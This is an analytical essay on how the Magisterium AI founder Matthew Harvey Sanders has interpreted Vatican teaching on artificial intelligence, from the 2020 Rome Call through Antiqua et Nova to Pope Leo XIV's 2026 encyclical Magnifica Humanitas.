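# Matthew Harvey Sanders on Vatican teaching about AI, from the Rome Call to Magnifica Humanitas

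## Who is Matthew Harvey Sanders, and what had the Vatican said about AI by January 2025?

Matthew Harvey Sanders is a Canadian entrepreneur who founded the technology company Longbeard and is its chief executive. He created Magisterium AI, a chatbot that uses Church documents to answer questions about the Catholic faith. It is named after the Magisterium, the Church's authority to teach, which the pope and bishops exercise. Since 2020 the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church (also called the Vatican), has published a series of texts on artificial intelligence, and Catholic and technology media have asked Sanders to comment on them. The Vatican invited him to the event on 25 May 2026 at which Pope Leo XIV launched *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI.

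Sanders came to the subject from Church work. The Archdiocese of Toronto, introducing Sanders (2026), in *A Closer Look at Magnifica Humanitas*, says he worked with its Office of Spiritual Affairs. In an Advent lecture in London in December 2025, he called Cardinal Thomas Collins, a former archbishop of Toronto, his "old boss". He also told the audience that he spoke as a builder and left the deep metaphysical distinctions to theologians and philosophers. According to the biography printed with the lecture, he has a background in theology, so he seems to have been describing his role more than his education.

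Longbeard, which The Catholic Register's *There are two divergent roads* (2025) places in Toronto, used to focus on websites and other digital infrastructure for clients that included the Holy See. In *Longbeard CEO, Matthew Sanders Talks Magisterium AI, Bridging Faith and Technology*, Sanders told the journalist Tom Thomas that Magisterium AI grew out of a request from the Pontifical Oriental Institute, a Jesuit-run school in Rome for the study of Eastern Christianity, which wanted to open its library to people who could not travel there. According to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024), he gave another motive at a forum at the institute in April 2024. His team had learned that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions, and the team wondered whether it could do better.

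Magisterium AI works by retrieval. It searches a curated collection of Church texts for material relevant to the question, writes its answer from what it finds, and links to the documents it used. A general chatbot can compose an answer from patterns learned from a large part of the internet, and the user may have no way to see where a given statement came from. In the version Sanders described to Thomas, users could choose between a mode confined to official teaching and a scholarly mode that added Augustine, Aquinas and biblical commentaries. The collection held roughly 8,000 works in April 2024 and, by Sanders's count, more than 29,000 by December 2025.

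A system that uses retrieval can still make mistakes. Catholic News Service asked Sanders about a case in which the system had answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, although recent Vatican guidance let priests judge when such a blessing was appropriate. He replied that the tool was more useful in some cases than in others, and that anyone whose answer seemed imperfect should talk to a human being.

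Sanders also sells products in the field he comments on, so he has a commercial interest in what the Church needs from AI. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What is Catholic AI?* describes Longbeard as having a generous free tier. Longbeard also lets other developers build on its system, which the prayer app Hallow uses for its chat feature. A week after the encyclical appeared, Sanders announced another product, Ephrem AI, which is due in 2027, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026).

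### How much authority the documents carry

The Vatican's texts on AI differ considerably in authority. A voluntary pledge commits only its signatories, and only to its stated terms. Catholics have no religious duty to follow it, even if a Vatican body drafted it. A papal message or speech is the pope's own teaching, but he writes it for a particular occasion, and it ranks well below his most formal documents. A doctrinal note comes from one or more Vatican departments, called dicasteries, and draws its authority from the pope's approval. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the pope and one of the most authoritative documents he issues. No pope had devoted one to AI before May 2026.

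These ranks apply to documents, and the same idea can appear in documents of different rank. Antiqua et Nova, the dicasteries' 2025 doctrinal note, quotes Pope Francis's earlier messages and speeches at length, which gave a number of his remarks a more formal standing than they originally had.

### The Rome Call and Pope Francis

The series began on 28 February 2020 with the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), a pledge from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body. The University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* lists the other signatories as Microsoft, IBM, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations and the Italian Ministry of Innovation. The pledge covers ethics, education and rights. It argues from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than Scripture, which presumably made it easier for companies and a UN agency to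 sign.

The signatories agreed on six principles:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency.
- **Impartiality:** nobody should create or act according to bias.
- **Reliability:** systems must work reliably.
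- **Security and privacy:** systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users.

The sponsors also wanted people to know when they are dealing with a machine. They suggested a "duty of explanation", under which a system would have to give individuals information on the logic behind its decisions. They also encouraged new regulation for high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

The Rome Call has no means of enforcement. Its sponsors "express their desire to work together", but they set up no audit, complaints procedure or penalty. Fortune (2020) expected critics to call it vague and impractical for this reason, and noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed. Microsoft's Brad Smith said in The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) that signing affirmed his company's commitment to focusing clearly on ethical issues. The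 Rome Call's website uses firmer wording, saying that signatories commit to "follow and comply with" the principles and that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Compliance is still left to each signatory's judgement.

Francis (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the 57th World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, that it was not enough to presume that designers would act ethically. He called for bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the people affected. He reasoned that technology is never neutral, because designers' personal, social and cultural values influence the choices that shape it. The effect of an AI system also depends on its owners' aims and the situation in which people use it. He concluded that human dignity and fraternity should be criteria for judging new technologies before anyone uses them.

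Francis applied that test in much of the message. He worried about systems that might decide who gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum, because one systematic error could be repeated across thousands of cases. He rejected treating a person as a set of data, partly because data about the past do not allow for a change of heart. He saw a substantial risk that a few would gain from AI's effects on employment while many became poorer. He warned against trying to overcome every human limit through technology, and held that people find fulfilment only if they accept that they are mortal creatures. His main political request was a binding international treaty to regulate the development and use of AI.

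Six months later, Pope Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address the group, according to ABC News' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven*. He read only part of his text aloud because time was limited, but the whole text entered the official record, according to the US bishops' conference's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*.

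The speech, which appears in full in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), centres on a distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine can choose one option among several, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. A decision, as Francis used the word, also takes practical wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy, which only human beings have. His example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program estimates the risk of a new crime from categories such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, and it may also have access to ethnic origin and credit rating. Its estimate can reproduce the prejudices built into those categories, and it cannot account for the fact that people sometimes act in ways nobody expected. A judge who simply follows the score leaves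 the prisoner's future to the program.

Lethal autonomous weapons select and strike targets without a human decision. In his peace message, Pope Francis called research on them a grave ethical concern and asked for meaningful human oversight. At the G7 he went further and asked governments to ban their use, saying, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

He also praised the Rome Call and its idea of "algor-ethics", his own word for the ethical moderation of algorithms. He defended the idea by arguing that people who cannot agree on a single set of global values may still find shared principles for resolving dilemmas. But he gave the main responsibility to politics, which he said must create the conditions for using AI well.

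Francis told the leaders in the speech that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts and merely rearranges what it finds. That claim has aged poorly. In December 2025, Sanders described to his London audience a Google DeepMind system that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, dated 28 January 2025, does not base its argument mainly on what machines cannot yet do. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, wrote it, and Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. They addressed it mainly to those who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped for a wider readership.

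The dicasteries' argument starts from the word "intelligence". John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who organised the 1956 workshop that launched the field, defined the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent in a human. Similarly, a machine passes the Turing Test if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. Both standards depend only on the machine's output. The dicasteries object that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person. It is embodied, since people learn through their senses, their emotions and the course of a bodily life, and relational, since they learn with and through others. It is also open to truth, in that people ask why things are as they are even when the answer is of no use to them. The dicasteries draw on Thomas Aquinas to argue that step-by-step reasoning (*ratio*) depends on a prior, intuitive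 grasp of the truth (*intellectus*). AI, by contrast, performs tasks and pursues goals by computing over data. They conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be seen as an artificial form of it.

The dicasteries think that even a much more capable machine would not refute this. In a footnote they consider artificial general intelligence, a single system able to do any task within the scope of human intelligence, and hold that even if it appeared truly intelligent it would remain "functional in nature". That protects the argument from technical progress, but it also means that no machine's performance could count against it. A reader who believes that intelligence is what a system can do will feel that the dicasteries have settled the question by definition.

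The dicasteries warn that if people equate intelligence with performing tasks, they may come to value one another by how well they perform them, at the expense of the unborn child, the unconscious patient and the old person who is suffering. In Christian teaching, a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God and does not vary with ability. The dicasteries make a related objection to transhumanism, the view that technology can and should carry human beings beyond their biological limits, because they think it treats the body as an obstacle rather than part of who a person is.

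The practical guidance follows from this account of the person. Only a human being can be a moral agent, so responsibility cannot pass to a machine. People who use AI to make a decision remain ultimately responsible for it, and someone must be accountable at each stage. The dicasteries concede that accountability is hard to assign, because it is difficult to trace how a deep neural network reached its result and the harm may appear only years later.

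On work, *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can raise productivity and create jobs, but objects that AI often forces workers to keep pace with machines, strips them of skills and puts them under automated surveillance. Quoting earlier papal teaching, it says progress should not aim to replace more and more human work. It treats work as a path to personal growth and a share in social life as well as a source of income, so generous payments to people without jobs would not by themselves make up for the loss of work.

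The dicasteries' comments on relationships apply more directly to chatbots. They write that AI can simulate empathy but cannot feel it, and that developers should never present a system as a person. Doing so for fraud, they say, is a grave wrong. They warn that children who grow used to chatbots may start to treat teachers as mere dispensers of information. They also warn believers that it is idolatry to turn to AI for the meaning that only God can give. They approve of AI that helps people understand complex ideas or directs them to sound sources, which would describe Magisterium AI when it works as intended.

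They repeat Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that such weapons make war easier to wage and so undermine the principle that force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. They say that some AI researchers' fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but they regard misuse by people with malicious intentions as the more pressing danger.

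*The Vatican's AI Ethics Trajectory* (2025), an essay from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, presents the path from the Rome Call to *Antiqua et Nova* as a move from aspiration to policy. That description fits the dicasteries' detailed account of particular harms better than it fits their remedies. The body of the note does not repeat Francis's 2023 request for a binding treaty. The dicasteries ask for regulation in general terms and otherwise rely on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them well. Families, companies, governments and international bodies are each left to work out their own part.

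## What did Sanders take from these documents, and what did he ask of Pope Leo?

Sanders has quoted popes on AI more often than he has discussed their documents. An early example is Tom Thomas's interview with him, *It's Time to Learn the Teachings of the Church Through AI*, published by Indian Catholic Matters. The interview is undated but probably took place in the winter of 2023–24, because Sanders quotes Francis's message for 1 January 2024 and calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped that February. When Thomas asked for favourite books or quotations on Catholicism and technology, Sanders named two books by Fr Philip Larrey, who writes about AI, and quoted without comment Francis's sentence that human dignity and fraternity must be "indisputable criteria for evaluating" new technologies "before they are employed".

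Sanders did not mention the Rome Call in his speeches in Edinburgh (September 2025), Soho (December 2025) or London (May 2026), in his long conversation with The Cognitive Revolution, or in his letter to a journal, *In Defense of Catholic AI* (2025). He named *Antiqua et Nova* in only one of these, the London lecture, though he had earlier opportunities. The Archdiocese of St Andrews & Edinburgh's notice for the Edinburgh conference, *Catholic Social Teaching and AI*, cites *Antiqua et Nova* as a reason for holding the event. Another speaker there, the entrepreneur Lucas Wall, praised the document in Catholic News Agency's *Church's voice 'vital' in guiding AI's future, symposium experts say* (2025). When Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, brought it up and asked what Sanders made of the last two popes' statements, Sanders answered in general terms that the popes had good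 advisers and saw great potential in AI, but knew as students of history that people do not always use great power responsibly.

Labenz got Sanders to discuss one line of Francis's peace message, the warning that AI may "pose a risk to our survival". Sanders took this to mean that people could wreck civilisation and set humanity back thousands of years. He doubted that Francis meant the death of every human being.

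Sanders commented directly on *Antiqua et Nova* only once, in the London lecture he published as *Staying Human* (Sanders, 2026). He said that when the Vatican's doctrinal office wanted a tool for thinking about AI, it chose section six of *Laborem Exercens*, Pope John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on work. That section distinguishes the objective dimension of work, which is what the worker produces, from the subjective dimension, which is what the work does to the worker. A trainee solicitor who drafts a contract produces a document, but she also learns judgement by getting drafts wrong and having a senior colleague correct her. John Paul II held that the subjective dimension matters more.

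This overstates the encyclical's place in the note. *Antiqua et Nova*, written by two dicasteries, begins with the meaning of intelligence, takes its central distinction from Aquinas, and applies the result to several subjects, including work. It does treat work as a path to personal growth, so Sanders's connection is reasonable, but it is more his argument than the note's. His report that, according to the note, only human beings are moral agents is better supported.

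### Is technology neutral?

In the interview with Thomas, Sanders also said that technology is a tool: "It's neither bad nor good. It comes down to ..." This conflicts with the message he had quoted, in which Francis argued that technology is never neutral. That is partly why Francis wanted people to evaluate a system before using it. There would be much less to evaluate beforehand if everything depended on how the system was used.

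The remark is also hard to reconcile with Sanders's reason for building Magisterium AI. He told Thomas that ChatGPT and Bard had learned from internet text that included misrepresentations of Church teaching. On that account, the fault arises while a company is building the system, before anyone uses it.

In September 2025 Sanders told an audience in Edinburgh that technology is "never merely a tool". Two months later he was more hesitant, telling The Cognitive Revolution that when he speaks at the Holy See he reminds people that AI is a tool, then adding, "maybe it's not a neutral tool, but it's a tool". In Soho, he said that secular models "reason with the logic of the crowd" because they have absorbed the whole internet. In 2026 he agreed that technology always carries its makers' intentions. He wants the Church to shape AI, and ThePrint reported his argument that whoever does so will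 shape "the anthropology of the next generation", meaning its understanding of what a human being is.

So Sanders came to accept Francis's position, though he did not say what changed his mind. He still calls AI a tool, but in his later statements he mostly uses the word to deny that a machine could be a person. In Soho he hoped for Catholics who could look at a robot and say, "You are a tool. I am a person." Someone can believe that and also believe that the tool carries its makers' values.

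### The five issues he raised in Edinburgh

In Edinburgh, Sanders compared the arrival of AI with the industrial upheaval that prompted *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIII defended workers and began modern Catholic social teaching. He set out five issues for the Church: the loss of work and meaning, transhumanism, weakened relationships, bias and concentrated power, and machine consciousness. *Antiqua et Nova* covers much of this. Sanders's statements elsewhere show that he agrees with the dicasteries on some points but not all.

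Sanders and the dicasteries agree about the value of work but differ over its future. The dicasteries object to making the replacement of human work a goal, whereas Sanders thinks it will happen whether or not anyone intends it. He told Thomas he would not be surprised if half the world's population were "conventionally unemployed" within ten years, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that about 80% of current jobs would probably go because competition would force employers to use machines. He saw an opportunity in this, since people who no longer had to earn a living could find out what they felt made to do, and buyers might pay extra for human-made goods. He called this the "Etsy economy", after the online marketplace for handmade goods. By May 2026 he was less hopeful about it, and said in London that it "does not scale to a civilisation".

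Sanders's view of transhumanism is close to that of the dicasteries. In Soho he called it a modern form of the Gnostic heresy, which treated the body as a cage. He told Labenz that the Church accepts technology that restores a person to full humanity, such as a robotic arm for someone who lost an arm in an accident. He thought it would object to parents who put off having a child until they could make the child cleverer by merging it with a machine. Labenz had asked about a harder case, a drug that gave people a thousand healthy years, which Magisterium AI had told him not to take. Such a drug would not merge anyone with a machine, and it could be described as preventing disease. Sanders did not say whether the Church would accept it.

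Sanders's worry about relationships resembles the note's warning about simulated empathy. He told his London audience that a machine can imitate presence with a suffering person but cannot replicate it, and that widespread use of AI in pastoral care would be an emergency if churches forgot the difference.

The dicasteries invoke subsidiarity in the note to divide up responsibility for AI. Sanders, concerned about concentrated power, applies the principle to ownership. He told Labenz that individuals should have their own AI systems and should not have to hand the details of their lives to one of four companies. For the same reason he favours open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that wide access would stop people with dark purposes from having powerful AI while everyone else was helpless. Labenz replied that parts of the open-source vision frightened him too. This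 is a serious objection, since open release also gives the models to the people Sanders is worried about.

Sanders and the dicasteries disagree most sharply about whether AI is intelligent. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI systems are "becoming increasingly intelligent", and he explained intelligence as having a model of the world and a persistent memory, and being able to reason and plan. This is the kind of functional definition the dicasteries reject when they deny that AI is an artificial form of intelligence. Sanders treats consciousness separately. He does not believe that any present system is conscious, but he would not rule it out for the future, because "I'm not God" and he does not know the whole of God's plan. He also said that Catholics have no agreed definition of consciousness, and that he had been pressing leading Church thinkers to work on one.

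He may have gone further in a debate with Marc Barnes, editor of the Catholic magazine New Polity. According to the description of New Polity's *Debate*, Sanders argued that the Vatican is open to the creation of "a true artificial intelligence". *Antiqua et Nova*, which describes even artificial general intelligence as merely functional, gives this claim little support. Individual officials, some of whom Sanders has met, may well be more open than the note, but their private views are not Church teaching.

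Sanders is mostly concerned with what AI will do to people's work, beliefs and relationships in peacetime. The five issues don't include autonomous weapons, although Francis asked the G7 leaders to ban their use and the dicasteries repeated the request.

He also wanted the Church to act as a convener. He told Catholic News Agency during the Edinburgh conference that AI companies did not want to be too prescriptive about what a world with AI should look like, and that "they welcome the wisdom of the Church". His evidence was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a member of the Vatican's academy of sciences, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had spoken publicly about the need for regulation. That was weak evidence that they wanted the Church's advice. Better evidence came the following May, when the Vatican announced that a co-founder of Anthropic would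 help Pope Leo launch his encyclical, as Winfield (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encyclical*.

### What Leo had said

Soon after his election in May 2025, Leo XIV gave Catholics working on AI reason to expect a major document. Two days after the election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question in *Rerum Novarum* during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and that developments in AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour" (quoted in The Catholic Herald, 2025). Sanders drew the same parallel in Edinburgh four months later.

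In June Leo wrote to an AI conference of his concern about what AI might do to children's intellectual and neurological development, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is focused on AI*. In November he told the Pontifical Academy for Life that medical professionalism could never be reduced to solving a problem. In London, Sanders used that remark to argue that an AI system can produce a diagnosis but "cannot be the doctor", because a doctor's work includes a relationship with the patient.

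Leo also sent a message that month to the Builders AI Forum, a gathering in Rome of people who develop AI for the Church. Sanders had founded the forum in 2024 and helped convene the 2025 meeting. In Soho a few weeks later, he quoted the message's statements that new technology can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation", that every design choice "expresses a vision of humanity", and that intelligence, artificial or human, "finds its fullest meaning in love, freedom and relationship with God". Sanders read the first phrase aloud twice and called the message "our marching order".

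Sanders, who builds AI, took this language as encouragement. He said that people who write code that serves the truth, and build systems that protect human dignity, are taking part in creation. Those conditions matter because Leo wrote only that innovation "can be" a way of taking part in creation. Leo's remark about design choices also applies to Catholic developers as much as to anyone in Silicon Valley, since a badly designed Catholic product would express a vision of humanity too. And a pope who greets a conference is not approving its organisers' products.

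### What he wanted Leo to write

Before Leo's election, Sanders had asked for Church leadership on AI, but not for a particular document. He told Thomas that the Church needed philosophers and theologians who understood the technology deeply and would speak out. At a panel discussion reported in China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025), he argued that the Church's guidance would be crucial because AI was so disruptive.

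By August 2025 many Vatican observers expected an encyclical, and Religion News Service asked several Catholics and AI experts what Leo's guidance should contain. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, wanted a new *Rerum Novarum* that would defend the people most affected by AI. John-Clark Levin, a researcher at the Yorktown Institute in Washington, feared that an encyclical would address the AI of the day and neglect the more powerful systems likely to follow. Sanders said, "Fear is not what people need from the pope right now." He thought they needed leadership, and that Leo would "basically just be wasting his time" if he called for a halt to AI development, because the United States and China would keep competing. He also hoped that people could come to see work as a way to use their gifts to serve others and glorify God.

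He said more about the content in November, in his conversation with The Cognitive Revolution. He would tell the pope to keep advising the world to slow down, but to spend most of his effort reminding people what human flourishing consists of, and so what civilisation is for. He thought this was the most important thing Leo could do, and that it would help people set priorities. Sanders likes the idea of a colony on Mars, for example, but thinks it may have to wait while some people cannot eat and some children cannot get a good education.

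Sanders did not want Pope Leo to issue detailed rules. He said that people in the industry would be "very wary" if Church leaders became too specific, because they were still struggling to understand the technology. He predicted that Leo's coming document would be a high-level reminder of what life is about, with encouragement to direct AI at the problems that matter most. Francis had taken a broader role, asking for a binding international treaty and a ban on the use of autonomous weapons. A pope can ask for either without knowing how a neural network works. Sanders runs a company that such rules might affect, so his preference for general principles suits his own interests. He also made the practical argument that the Trump administration seemed unwilling to accept regulation that would give China an advantage.

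Sanders preferred flourishing to ethics as a basis for aligning AI, or making it pursue the right aims. He told Labenz that companies avoid ethics because nobody can agree whose ethical framework to use, but that people find it easier to agree on what they need to live well. Researchers could then measure flourishing and train models to respect it. Francis had dealt with the same difficulty differently at the G7, where he argued that people who disagree about values can still find shared principles. Appealing to flourishing probably does not avoid the dispute. One of Sanders's examples of common sense was that it is good to have a mother and father in one's life, which many people would consider a contested claim.

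Shortly before the encyclical appeared, Sanders discussed in a recorded programme what Catholics could expect it to contain, according to the description reposted in Musings of Old Curmudgeon's *He Made ChatGPT Learn Everything About Catholicism* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the Vatican announced that Leo would launch the encyclical a week later. Sanders gave his London lecture to an invited audience of Christian leaders on 20 May. The lecture contains his most explicit request for a papal text.

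Most of the lecture led up to that request. Sanders expected AI to replace much entry-level office work by 2028. He thought artificial general intelligence might arrive around 2030, and that by about 2036 many people might no longer need to work to survive, though he said he held these dates loosely. Some of his evidence was about changes already under way, such as a 38% fall in British job adverts for highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025. Much of the rest came from the heads of AI companies. He presented them as reluctantly admitting the harm their own products would do, but a forecast that AI will soon do most office work is also good advertising for companies that sell it.

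He then argued that machines cannot reach the subjective dimension of work, citing a finding in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that productivity gains from AI were "weaker or negative in tasks requiring more judgment". He counted this as independent support, alongside the Church's teaching and Pope Leo. The finding does not support his claim, because it measures how much AI helped with certain tasks at a certain time, and better models may change the result. The subjective dimension is what happens to the worker, and a trainee whose job disappears loses the chance to learn from it even if the machine's judgement is excellent. John Paul II's distinction does not depend on the Stanford finding, and Sanders's case is stronger without it.

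The distinction explains why he thought money would not be enough. He called universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, "necessary and insufficient". It would replace the wage, but "no government programme has ever given a person a vocation." He quoted Leo's statement of December 2025 that human beings are called to be co-workers in creation and not merely "passive consumers" of what AI generates. His own answer was the parish, and he pictured small communities where people would use their gifts because they felt called to. He urged clergy to begin preparing their congregations at once.

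Sanders said that *Rerum Novarum* had dealt with the industrial worker and *Laborem Exercens* with workers of the late industrial age, but that the Church still lacked "the document for the post-work worker". The gap is real, because Leo XIII could defend workers through just wages, rest and trade unions only if employers needed them, and people whom no employer needs have nothing to bargain with. Sanders thought Leo XIV was the right man to write the new document but would need help from theologians who understood transformers, the design behind today's language models, and from economists who had not "quietly conceded the question to Silicon Valley".

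In the lecture, Sanders spoke of "the encyclical that will matter in 2035", which people would have to start thinking about now, but he did not mention that another was five days away. *Staying Human* (2026), an account of the event by the charity Together for the Common Good, reports hope in the question session that the nearer encyclical would set out a clear vision of human flourishing and help redirect resources from the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to tools that serve people. The account does not attribute that hope to Sanders, although he had told Labenz in November that he wanted the first part, the vision of human flourishing.

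## How does Sanders read the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas?

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it in Rome ten days later. It is nearly 42,000 words long (Deseret News, 2026). The subtitle mentions AI, but much of the text is about other subjects. The first two chapters cover the history and principles of Catholic social teaching, the third covers AI and power, the fourth truth, work and freedom, and the fifth war and peace. Fr Philip Larrey, whose books Sanders had once recommended to Tom Thomas, said in *AI's choice* (Amundson, 2026) that people were coming to see it as Leo's encyclical on social theory more than on AI. Larrey thought Leo had kept to principles because anything he said about the technology itself would soon be outdated.

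### Babel, Jerusalem and "disarming" AI

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, begins with two building projects from the Bible. The people of Babel, who share one language and one technology, build a tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves. They end up scattered and unable to understand one another. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, returns to a ruined Jerusalem and gives each family a section of the wall to rebuild. Leo uses the two stories to ask whether people are building out of pride and self-sufficiency, or together and with God at the centre. He wants this question to replace the question of whether to say yes or no to technology.

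Leo also makes an argument about power. He writes that states used to direct most innovation, but private and often transnational companies now drive it, some with more resources than many governments. This is one reason he repeats Francis's teaching that technology is not neutral. In the abstract, technology is neither evil nor a solution to humanity's problems, but in practice it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". When an algorithm distributes jobs or benefits, a "veneer of neutrality" can hide an injustice and make it harder to challenge.

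Leo's remedy is to "disarm" AI, which "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating ...". It requires people to stop assuming that technical power brings a right to govern. Leo intended the word's military overtone. According to The Pillar's *Pope Leo*, he told the launch audience that he had deliberately chosen a strong word, compared AI to nuclear energy, and spoke of autonomous weapons that are practically beyond human control.

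On work, Leo warns that a society which forces many people into inactivity impoverishes them humanly and culturally. He also writes about the people whose labour goes into AI. Steven Umbrello, a philosopher at the University of Turin, told the National Catholic Register (*'A Hopeful Document'*, 2026) that this passage should keep wealthy Catholic users up at night, because the people who label data and screen disturbing material for chatbots are mostly young women in poorer countries, often working for pennies. Leo also objects to platforms that capture users' time by exploiting their vulnerabilities, and recommends "digital sobriety".

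His teaching on human limits underlies the rest. He accepts that people should relieve suffering, but he does not regard illness, old age and weakness as mere faults to remove, because they make room for compassion and wisdom and can bring a person closer to God. He adds a social argument, quoted by Deseret News, that a reader can accept without sharing his belief in grace: once people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they find it easier to accept that some lives are "less useful, less desirable or less worthy".

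### Who was on the platform?

According to The Pillar, no pope had presented his own encyclical this way before. Leo shared the platform in the Vatican's New Synod Hall with two cardinals, two professors and Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. Fortune (2026) called Olah a curious choice because he is a self-declared atheist and a billionaire.

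Olah (2026), in *Address by Christopher Olah*, began by admitting that commercial and geopolitical pressure, pride, and ambition can conflict with doing the right thing at every leading AI lab, including his own. He therefore wanted critics who did not share those incentives. He asked for the Church's help with three questions: how to share the gains from AI with the global poor when a handful of wealthy nations develop it, what human flourishing will look like once AI is widespread, and what kind of thing an AI model is.

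Sanders, who watched from the hall, told Deseret News it was remarkable that Leo had addressed Olah directly and proposed that they tackle the problem together. "We've been waiting for something like this for so long," he said. Three weeks later, in an article for the Archdiocese of Toronto, Sanders wrote that a frontier laboratory had asked the Church "to be its conscience". Olah's request was more modest. He asked religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments for informed criticism, which does not replace a company's own conscience.

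Matthew Walther, writing in The New York Times the day after the launch, thought Olah should not have been there. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Eh?* (2026), he asked readers to imagine Leo XIII inviting the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller to hear him speak on the dignity of labour. According to Newser's summary of the essay, *Op-Ed* (2026), Walther also found the encyclical cautious and unfocused, and objected that Leo XIV treated AI as a technology to manage ethically. Walther wanted a declaration of war, so the presence of an AI executive at the launch was bound to look to him like further proof that he would not get one.

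Sanders did not regard the invitation as an endorsement. "The Holy See is not selecting a preferred partner from the AI industry," he told the National Catholic Register. He said it was engaging all the companies on its own terms and with its own framework. Some evidence supports this. Microsoft and IBM had signed the Rome Call six years earlier, and Fr Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley parish priest who advises Anthropic on ethics, told The Pillar that the Vatican intended to send a delegation to Silicon Valley. But Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker on the platform, and readers could easily see the invitation as an endorsement. Amundson wrote of the company's "AI ethics alliance with the Holy See" in an otherwise friendly report that quotes Sanders at length.

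Sanders's reply also fails to answer most of Walther's objection. Walther objects to Rockefeller because he was an industrialist, so inviting his competitors as well would not have helped. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who advised Leo on the encyclical, came closer to answering the objection. He told The Pillar that dialogue tests the companies' goodwill, that bad faith soon becomes obvious, and that the Church can say so if the talks break down. This defence depends on the Church's willingness to speak up and on bad faith being as easy to spot as Czerny believes.

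Later reporting partly supports both sides. According to Hale (2026), in *NYT*, the New York Times reported in September that Olah had seen an advance copy of the encyclical days before the launch and proposed withdrawing because of its treatment of AI consciousness. Leo did not give way, even at the risk of losing his guest over a doctrinal point, which suggests that he was not writing to please Olah. Hale also reports that Anthropic lobbied papal advisers afterwards, the kind of influence that critics of the invitation would have expected.

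### Sanders's advice to Catholics in Toronto

Sanders gave his fullest reading in two question-and-answer articles for the Archdiocese of Toronto, which parishes reposted on 17 and 22 June. The Catholic Register published an excerpt from the series in August as *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026). The questions were about how ordinary Catholics should live with AI, so the articles are closer to pastoral advice than to commentary.

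In the earlier article, Sanders finds three responsibilities in the encyclical. Catholics must remain "profoundly human", which he takes to mean protecting what is human in themselves and their neighbours. They must practise discernment by learning about the technology and avoiding both doom and hype. And they must share the work, as Nehemiah's families did when each rebuilt a section of the wall. One person's section might be raising children with these tools in the house, and another's might be mentoring a colleague. All of this is faithful to Leo's opening pages. Sanders also explains the teaching on neutrality well, and without the hesitation of his earlier remarks. He writes that a system designed to hold attention or to flatter a user into dependence already has that purpose built in, so a Catholic should ask who made a tool and on what terms, as well as whether the use is good.

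Sanders's practical advice is less consistent. He suggests giving AI the drudgery, in which he includes formatting, searching and "the first rough draft". But people often work out what they think by writing a first draft. In London a month earlier, Sanders had relied on John Paul II's teaching that what work does to the worker matters more than what it produces. By that standard, writing a bad draft may be better for a beginner than getting a good one from a machine.

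Sanders (2026) returns to the problem in *Navigating AI through Magnifica Humanitas*, where he names four risks in everyday use. One is that people slowly lose their own judgement as they hand over the thinking along with the task. His remedy is to keep checking facts and exercising one's critical faculties so that they do not waste away. That is sound advice, but it is harder to follow for someone who has also handed over the first draft, where much of that exercise happens.

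The other risks are the erosion of real relationships, manipulation by platforms that sell attention, and the loss of jobs, especially for the young. Sanders notes that Leo is less worried that people will mistake a chatbot for a person than that they "may gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections", because a system that is always available and agreeable makes friendship seem like too much effort. Sanders says the pope dwells on this risk most, but the layout of the encyclical makes that doubtful. Leo gives whole parts of a chapter to truth, work and dependency, and another chapter to power and war, while no heading mentions artificial companionship.

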